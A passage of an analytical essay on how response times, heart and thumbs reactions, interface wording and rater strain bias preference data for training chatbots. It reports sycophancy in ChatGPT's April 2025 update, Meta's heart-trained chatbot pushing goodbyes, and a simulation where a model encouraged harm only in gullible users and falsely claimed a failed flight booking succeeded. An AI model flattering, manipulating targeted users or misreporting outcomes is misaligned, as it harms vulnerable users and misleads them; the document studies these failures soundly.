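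Using the times to weight labels is riskier. Suppose a rater with v = 2 gets tired and settles for half as much evidence, so that her boundaries move from ±1/2 to ±1/4. She now chooses A only 73% of the time instead of 88%, and her mean time falls from 0.190 to 0.058. A developer who still assumed the old boundaries would calculate v as 4, which would make her preference seem twice as strong even though her choices had become less reliable.

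Comparing each rater's response times only with her own corrects for people who always read slowly, but not for a rater who speeds up as she tires, unless the developer also separates early judgements from late ones. It also doesn't correct for answer length. Long answers take longer to read, so if a developer gives slow choices less weight, comparisons between long answers will tend to count for less, whatever the rater thought of them.

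Raters may also choose slowly because they are being careful. Suppose that in the business-plan example, 73 of the 100 raters quickly chose the warm answer, A, and the other 27 took longer to choose B because they checked the founder's figures. Halving the weight of the slow votes leaves 73 votes against 13.5 and raises the fitted gap in favour of A from 1 to about 1.69. The model would then favour warmth more strongly because the rule discounted the raters who found the flaw.

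Recording response times is therefore easier to justify than training on them. When ResponseRank used times from MultiPref, in which people compared chatbot answers, they did not improve the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times might help with a simpler rating form, but nobody can tell how much from simulations or food choices.

### From hesitation to a model's answers

None of these five papers traces a hesitation cue through to a language model's outputs. Kaufmann and colleagues evaluate only the reward model on MultiPref and leave tests on language-model policies to future work. Sawarni and colleagues outline a way to combine response times with direct preference optimisation but don't test it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measure how well a model predicts people's choices, while Xing studies what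 can be learned from the choices and response times themselves.

In the closest experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots and a driving task, using reward models that had learned the strength of each preference. These policies generally did better than those trained on choices alone, but the differences were often within the margin of error, and the strengths came from the simulator's true scores, not from human hesitation.

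## Approval reactions from users

Researchers have traced the effects of approval cues further than those of hesitation cues. A team at Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions, tested it on real users and recorded how its answers changed. OpenAI has described how a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data went wrong, although that update changed several things at once.

### How a click becomes a training target

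A user who taps a heart usually sees only one answer, so the developer treats the heart as a yes-or-no outcome and trains a reward model to predict it. If an answer has the score s, the predicted chance of a heart is

P(heart) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the second answer's score set to zero. Training uses the same logarithmic penalty as it does for pairs.

It is hard to tell why a user tapped the heart when there is no other answer to compare with the one they tapped it on. If the founder with the business plan gets useful advice about cash flow and then taps a heart on the chatbot's goodbye, the training file attaches the heart to the goodbye. She may have been grateful for the advice, relieved to have finished, or pleased that the chatbot agreed with her about her prices.

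Written thanks are easier to interpret when users explain them. *WildFeedback* (2024), a project that builds training data from chat logs, counts "thank you" as a sign of satisfaction. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, quote a programmer at Google who thanked a coding assistant because its suggestion had fixed a build error. Unlike a bare "thanks" or a heart, that message reports that the suggestion worked.

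Meta's researchers tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired judgements from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the resulting model was only about 3% less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on full pairs. But the labels came from people who had compared two answers. The test shows that a developer can train a reward model without pairs, but it does not show whether a user's heart reaction means the same thing as a considered choice.

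### Who reacts

Very few messages get a reaction. On Meta's chatbot, users give a heart by pressing and holding a message, and they do this for about 0.1% of the model's messages. Nam and colleagues counted thumbs ratings in Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. The 372 programmers in their sample rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues think people have little reason to interrupt their work to give a rating.

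People's own accounts suggest a much higher rate. In a survey reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 76.0% of 526 respondents had used ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, and 53.3% of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. A single visit can contain many messages, so the survey and the logs don't necessarily contradict each other. Respondents may also have overestimated how often they click.

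When reactions are this rare, a small group can supply most of them. Suppose 5% of users give hearts to 1% of messages and everyone else gives hearts to 0.05%. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, as at Meta, and the 5% supply just over half the hearts. A reward model trained on these hearts would learn mainly what that group likes.

Meta's researchers also found that hearts appeared mostly in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or wanted help with personal writing. A reward model trained on such data learns little about tax questions, for example, but will still score answers to them.

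Users write criticism to chatbots more often than praise. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the programmers' messages and found that about 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive. *WildFeedback* found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 longer conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5,447. One likely reason is that users have to write again to get a better answer but can leave once they are satisfied. A developer who collects only heart reactions therefore misses most of the complaints.

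Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of users' messages in two collections of chat logs. In both, the messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen messages, so the positive feedback isn't a random sample of good answers either.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with people coming back. Among new users, those whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how many prompts each person sent on the first day, but sociable people may both tap more hearts and stay longer. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts,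 so few users can differ by that much.

The team collected a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's answer and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. An answer that a user loved but didn't heart therefore got the same label as one the user hated. To give the reward model enough hearts to learn from, the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts from 0.1% to 10%. This multiplies every answer's odds of a heart by about 111 but doesn't change the ranking of answers.

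The reward model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, predicted hearts well. Given one later message that had received a heart and one that had not, it would score the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts during live tests.

The reward model was much worse at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward.

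They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the system drew four answers and trained the chatbot on the one that the relevant reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Two reward models based on annotators' judgements scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. The heart model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

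| Weight on hearts | Messages that got a heart | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one, which amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The evidence for the smaller rise is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller rise runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. One user can send many prompts and give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 28% rise is much harder to attribute to chance.

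The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of its answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The versions trained on hearts also tried to end conversations, and they asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. In another, the version with the larger weight on the heart reward kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

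Training made the chatbot say "bye" more often because users often gave a heart as a closing note. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get a heart as an average message, so "bye" appeared about twice as often in messages with hearts as in messages generally. A chatbot that only imitated the messages with hearts would have gone from saying "bye" in 0.72% of its answers to about 1.4%. Both versions exceeded that, reaching 2.0% and 2.8%, so training seems to have strengthened the habit as well as copied it. This comparison is rough because the conversations in the training data may have differed from those in the live test.

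But goodbyes account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If answers with "bye" still got hearts at twice the average rate, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of answers would raise total hearts by about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, perhaps the warmer tone or polite closings that didn't use the word "bye".

This is the most complete example so far of an unintended cue affecting a chatbot's behaviour. But the experiment compared versions trained with and without a heart reward, so it measured the combined effect of all users' hearts. To isolate the effect of hearts that people gave as a farewell, Meta would have had to train another version without them.

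### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

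On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The GPT‑4o update had included candidate improvements in several areas, including the use of user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One of these changes was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

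Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Adding a new reward can weaken an old one. Suppose the primary reward scores the critical answer to the business plan 1 point higher than the warm answer, and the thumbs reward scores the warm answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the critical answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the warm answer leads by 0.2, even though neither reward's scores have changed. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

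Before the update's release, most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

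The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. The results OpenAI looks at in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. If training has taught a model to please the users who give these ratings, more thumbs-up in the test will confirm that the training worked but won't show that it worked through flattery.

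Counting how many people return may not solve this. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's earlier post promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but if the company measures satisfaction by whether people return, the flattering version would have scored well on that too.

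It is unclear how much of the chatbot's sycophancy the thumbs signal caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to a single cause, giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in public. The same article contains evidence that the problem was older. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward in April, it can't explain the sycophancy of the March version.

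Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story, also blame GPT-4o's sycophancy on a shift towards user feedback. Further passages, quoted in online notes on the story, describe a method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization". It used the choices between two answers that ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method did well with users but showed little improvement in internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees had warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe.

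Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs ratings, the memory feature and the other choices each contributed to the problem. That would require comparing versions of the model with one of them removed at a time, and OpenAI has not described such a comparison in its posts.

### Can a model learn whom to flatter?

In November 2024, months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* described small models that learned to treat a minority of simulated users differently, a more alarming result than general flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. They let it talk to the simulated users, trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process several times. A language model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied the ratings.

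In the therapy setting, users told the chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, violence or theft. At first, every simulated user gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them, and the model soon learned to do so. The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way. Text at the start of each conversation hinted at the type of user, describing the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice.

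Averaging ratings over all users doesn't stop a model from learning to treat a small group differently, because the model can infer who it is talking to. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% only of caution. A model that is always cautious gets approval from 98% of users, but one that adapts to each user gets it from everyone, so training favours adapting whenever the conversation contains a clue about which group the user is in. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change in behaviour. Adding safety data during training had little effect, and filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in another.

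The result depends on what the researchers built into the simulation. They told the simulator which users would reward harm and put clues about the users' characters into the text. In a related setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers call that setup unrealistic. No real people took part in any of the experiments.

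They argue that the finding still matters as long as a small fraction of real users give such ratings. That makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how often it would arise. Real ratings are also scarce. At Meta's rate, 2% of users would supply only about 20 hearts per million messages, unless they reacted more often than other people. A service with billions of messages would collect plenty, but the useful clues would be harder to pick out because real conversations vary far more than the simulated ones.

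Evidence from real users has since supported parts of this account. Meta's live test showed that training on approval can change a chatbot's behaviour in ways its developers didn't want, though the reported changes were mild. Anthropic's data on its chatbot Claude suggest that people sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers used software to look for three risks in conversations with Claude: that the user might come to believe something false, let the chatbot make moral judgements for her, or leave it to decide or act on matters where her own values should count. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. In a separate part of the study, the researchers found people who regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted.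 One wrote that "it wasn't me". If a user gives a thumbs-up before sending such a message, the rating can't reflect later regret.

However, the researchers only observed these conversations. They didn't show the same users a more cautious answer to see which they rated higher, and people who want to be told what to do may rate answers generously in general. Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

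Neither study shows that a released chatbot has learned to pick out vulnerable users. Meta compared types of conversation but did not report how results differed between more and less vulnerable people. The Claude study measured which conversations users approved of but did not test the effects of training on that approval.

### How developers use reactions now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise in its posts to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and in the later post it called the signal "often useful".

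Commercial pressure has since pushed OpenAI towards using more user feedback. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Two months later, Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. He reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described its effect on daily use as a "'wow' bump".

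Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI said it had considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now pick a tone such as "friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic the chatbot is, so OpenAI has less need to infer from clicks how warm everyone wants it to be. The statement concerns feedback in general and does not establish that OpenAI trained either model on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

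Other companies have said less about their products. Meta's researchers recommend using the heart model to help decide which versions to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Nam and colleagues at Google suggest searching what programmers write for strong feelings, to find conversations worth studying or training on. These are proposals from research papers, and none of these accounts reports how much weight a current product puts on hearts or thumbs.

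### What a thumbs-down can tell a developer

Users know things that a paid annotator can't easily find out. The programmer at Google knows whether the code now runs, and the founder will eventually learn whether her money lasted. OpenAI argues for using the thumbs signal on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It published no figures to support this, but two findings are consistent with it. In Meta's data, new users who gave more thumbs-down were less likely to stay. In Google's data, thumbs tended to match the tone of programmers' messages, although only 32 turns had both a thumb and a message with a clear positive or negative tone.

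The evidence for written complaints is better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 answers that real users had criticised. They asked language models to improve each answer, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it.

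Another language model then compared the two revisions. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, this judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Such misjudgments could help explain why earlier work, including that of Liu and colleagues, found user feedback disappointing. They are also a reason to be wary of replacing users with AI judges, which may overlook faults that users notice.

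The figures from real conversations should be treated with some caution because they rely on a language model's classifications of whether each problem had been fixed, which agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they planted errors in good answers and then supplied simulated complaints. The kappa in that test was 0.81, and complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

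A bare thumbs-down carries much less information than a written complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to discard about half of the complaints they found in real conversations because those complaints concerned one person's wishes. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it isn't vegan. A thumbs-down on that recipe would look the same as one on a recipe with the wrong cooking time.

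A thumbs-down can train a model to behave badly even when it marks a real failure. In one setting of the November 2024 simulation, a chatbot's booking tool failed when it tried to book a flight. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot told them about the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

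## How interfaces and working conditions shift the recorded choice

A cue that changes which answer the rater picks also changes the recorded label. The developer sees "A preferred to B" and can't tell whether the rater would have chosen B with more time, with a different question on the screen or after an easier week at work.

### Choosing without an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues trace this problem to survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seem to have had no opinion, and their replies are called non-attitudes. The pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

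A rater who forms a preference on the spot has relevant views, such as valuing both encouragement and hard numbers, but hasn't yet used them to decide which answer is better. The way the question is asked can then affect the decision. In gambling experiments from 1971, people chose one bet over another and then put a higher value on the one they had rejected. Similarly, a rater could pick the warm answer, A, in a side-by-side comparison but give the critical answer, B, a higher score on a five-point scale.

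A rating scale with no midpoint, like Anthropic's early one, makes raters choose between answers even when they see no difference. Time pressure pushes them towards features they can judge at a glance. An earlier question, or the answer they read first, can draw their attention to one consideration and away from others.

The harm from non-attitudes depends mostly on what influences raters who have no opinion, and it is limited if they choose at random. Suppose 60% of raters have an opinion about the business-plan answers, and 73% of those prefer A. If the other 40% choose at random, A wins about 64% of the votes, and the fitted gap in favour of A falls from 1 to about 0.57. If they all choose A because it is friendlier and therefore easier to approve of, A wins about 84%, and the gap rises to about 1.64.

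Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions about values, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies in conversations, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

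Both figures probably overstate how inconsistent raters are. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged that 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that deserved different ratings. In PRISM, the test matched prompts but not answers, and a rater may reasonably give different scores to different answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers.

An appendix reports a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold, and does not explain the difference. That rate stays between 54% and 55% from loosely matched prompts to identical ones. If the test measured inconsistency in rating the same material, closer matches should have received more similar scores.

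The researchers then narrowed PRISM to 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to mistakes in using the tool, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and the remaining one to a real but unsettled opinion.

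These cases are better evidence, but they can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at scores that differed. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it's unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes. The researchers also matched replies without requiring the preceding conversation to be the same. In one case, the user thanked the chatbot for its advice, and the same polite reply got 100 once and 50 another time, but the person may have been scoring the advice.

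PluriHarms can be used to test framing because it includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of comparisons. The averages are a better guide to what a reward model would learn. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average changed by only 1.1 points because the differences nearly cancelled out. For two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave ratings that far apart, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7.

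The reactor wording seems to have acted as a cue that moved people in the same direction, while the app wording moved them in different directions. But this interpretation assumes that the two reactor requests are equivalent, a judgement made by one researcher. The lower-rated version mentions maximising power output, which may sound less like sabotage.

The wording of the question in a rating interface may also affect the recorded choice. In a survey of 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues varied this wording too, asking either "How much do you like this answer?" or how much the person preferred the response. They report results for only two reworded pairs of harm prompts, one of which showed a significant shift (p = 0.025). To test the effect of answer order, they propose showing the same rater the same pair in both orders. If the rater's choice changes with the order, the layout has influenced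 it. They didn't run this test on either dataset.

### Does filtering remove errors or people?

The earlier figure of 18.6% for prompts whose majority verdict on harm flipped after filtering comes from PluriHarms, as does the claim in the paper's abstract that filtering moves average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Both results rely on a different measure of inconsistency that doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts.

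Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the themes on which all three agreed. They took each rater who had judged at least five prompts in a theme and calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of an equal number of her ratings drawn at random

The ratio is near 0 if the rater gave everything in the theme similar ratings, and near 1 if her ratings varied as much within the theme as across all her work. Ghafouri and colleagues take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

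This measure can penalise careful raters. If two themes, weapons and privacy, each have as many mild prompts as dangerous ones, a rater who gives every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10 has a ratio of 0. A rater who gives the dangerous prompts 90 and the mild ones 10 in both themes has a ratio of about 1. The filter would keep the first rater, who looked only at the topic, and drop the second, who distinguished dangerous requests from mild ones.

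Raters with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the other raters did. This is the difference between the two groups, not the effect of filtering one out. If each group supplied half the ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. If 17 prompts were 18.6% of the total, there would be about 91 prompts. If the percentage combines both counts, there would be about 150, and using only the more consistent half would have flipped only about 11% of the verdicts.

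Some flips would happen whichever raters the researchers dropped, because a few votes can decide a borderline prompt. The simulation has no comparison with a randomly chosen half of the raters, so it is unclear how many of the 17 flips were related to inconsistency.

Filtering out raters with high ratios may well remove a point of view. Raters with higher ratios tended to find prompts less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. But strict raters may give nearly every prompt on a serious theme a score close to 100, which leaves little room for their scores to vary. In that case, the filter would favour strict raters over lenient ones, even if the lenient ones were sure of their views.

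Filtering out inconsistent raters doesn't seem to single out a demographic group, since age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. The raters also didn't divide into reliable and unreliable groups, so any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would be more informative, because a lenient rater should be lenient again, while the ratings of someone without an opinion would change. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering on these measures would improve a reward model.

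### Confident answers and leading questions

A cue can also come from the answer's own style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They told five models from 2023 to answer some prompts cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others authoritatively, as if expert in it. Crowd workers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully to estimate the true error rates.

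The full results in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* include these rates of factual errors:

| Tone requested | Crowd workers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the confident answers, where the crowd workers found the fewest. The number of errors the workers missed grew from about 5 per 100 answers to about 22. The requested tone also changed how often the models made mistakes, so this increase is better evidence of bias than the workers' rates alone. The sample was small, with about 60 answers per instruction style, and the researchers who supplied the "true" rates knew the hypothesis.

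Lack of time may explain part of the result. The workers could look facts up, but they earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that the typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Workers can notice tone as they read, but they have to search to check a date or a dosage.

A general impression can also spill over into specific judgements. In a related test, Hosking and colleagues showed workers answers paired with the wrong prompt. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Adding raters won't necessarily help with such biases because annotators can all agree and still be wrong, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, points out.

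Hosking and colleagues also looked for priming, the influence of an earlier question on a later answer. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group went through the checklist of errors before giving a score. Errors on the checklist almost always correlated more strongly with the second group's scores than with the first group's, and the researchers concluded that the checklist had primed the second group.

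That is plausible, but the second group supplied both the error marks and the scores. A worker who disliked an answer might mark more errors in it and also score it lower, which would raise the correlation even if the checklist had no influence. Comparing the second group's scores with a third group's error marks would avoid this problem.

If priming did occur, it could change which model looks best. Workers without the checklist rated Falcon 40B highest on average, at 3.79 against 3.76 for MPT 30B. Workers who had filled in the checklist rated MPT above Falcon, at 3.77 against 3.66, and MPT had made fewer errors of most kinds. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A developer might welcome such priming, since a rater who has just looked for errors may judge more carefully. The priming is an unintended cue only if the developer wanted a general impression and unknowingly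 collected something closer to an error count.

### A hypothesis about strained raters

Working conditions could have a similar effect over weeks or months. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. A rater who has spent days reading about abuse might prefer a chatbot that comforts the user at length over one that soon suggests a helpline.

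A *rater state shift* is a systematic and lasting change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-regulation during the work. It becomes a *rater state confound* when the rater's label reflects this state rather than a stable judgement of the answers. If many raters share working conditions and their labels shift together, the result is *correlated rater state bias*.

In the Bradley-Terry model, this means that each answer's score depends on the rater's state, s:

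P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A, s) − r(B, s))))

Strain or a bad mood changes a comparison only if it affects one answer more than the other, though lowering both scores equally could still affect a thumbs-up or a score for a single answer. Suppose a rested rater scores the critical answer, B, 1 point above the warm answer, A, and so chooses A 27% of the time. If strain adds 1.5 points to the value she puts on warmth, A leads by half a point, and she chooses it 62% of the time.

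Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways raters could come under such strain. Workers may move between labelling harmful content and comparing chatbot answers for the same contractor, and carry strain from one task to the other. If so, a rater's choices should depend on her earlier assignments. Comparing answers can also be distressing in itself when the prompts concern self-harm or violence. If this causes the strain, her choices should drift within a session as the share of such prompts rises.

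They make five predictions:

1. The longer raters have worked with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Finished models show this style most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma and least on neutral ones.
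4. Affected models offer more validation for each suggestion or referral when a user is in distress.
5. When a prompt falls between a call for support and a safety risk, affected models tend to offer support where others would give a stock refusal.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that no direct evidence from preference raters supports the hypothesis that distressed raters choose more validating answers. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have reported disturbing material, heavy workloads and little support. Psychological research suggests that feelings influence judgements and that distressed people seek closeness, but it doesn't establish that distressed raters would choose more validating answers for somebody else. Strain could also make them numb, or impatient with emotional language.

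Only the first prediction concerns raters' choices directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Even with those records, a developer would have to rule out changes in the mix of tasks over the same period. The other four predictions concern finished models and are weak evidence about the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast their hypothesis with training that makes a model equally warm on every topic, which few developers would want. If a company deliberately trained its chatbot to comfort grieving users and answer factual questions plainly, much the same pattern would appear even if the raters were fully rested.

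Their proposed pilot study wouldn't settle the question either. It compares three stages in the training of Tülu 3 8B, a small open model trained with preference ratings from GPT-4o. Because those ratings didn't come from people, the pilot can't detect the effects of strain on human raters, though it can test whether their measures of emotional style work.

### When the rater wrote the prompt

Whether raters wrote the prompt themselves may also affect their choices. Under the author-coupling conjecture, people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters of the same answers do. For example, a founder asking about her own plan has a stake in hearing that it is good, while a paid annotator does not. If the conjecture is right, heart and thumb ratings from a product's users will favour agreement more than labels from annotators who judge other people's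 prompts.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This finding isn't enough to support the conjecture. If independent raters favor such answers as strongly as authors do, the conjecture is false, even though the labels still reward agreement.

Instructions could also narrow the difference. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to imagine having sent the prompt themselves and to consider how happy they would be with each answer. An independent rater who follows this instruction closely might reward agreement as the founder would.

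A natural test compares authors with independent raters who judge the same pairs. If 73% of authors and 62% of independent raters chose the agreeable answer, the fitted gaps would be about 1 and 0.5, so authorship would account for about half a point. But authors know things that other people don't. The founder, for example, may know that her sister has promised to cover the first few months, which would make B's warning useless to her.

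For this reason, the comparison needs prompts that contain a checkable mistake, such as a wrong total in the founder's budget. Agreeing with the mistake would also be sycophancy as Shapira and colleagues define it. The founder might still choose the answer that accepts her total because she believes it rather than because she likes being agreed with. Showing her the correct total before she rates the answers would help separate the two reasons, since it should correct a mistaken belief but might not change a preference for agreement.

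## What aggregating labels removes and what it strengthens

When a developer combines many raters' labels, the effects of idiosyncratic cues tend to cancel, but the effects of shared cues don't. The usual way of merging labels can even make a shared cue's effect look stronger than it was.

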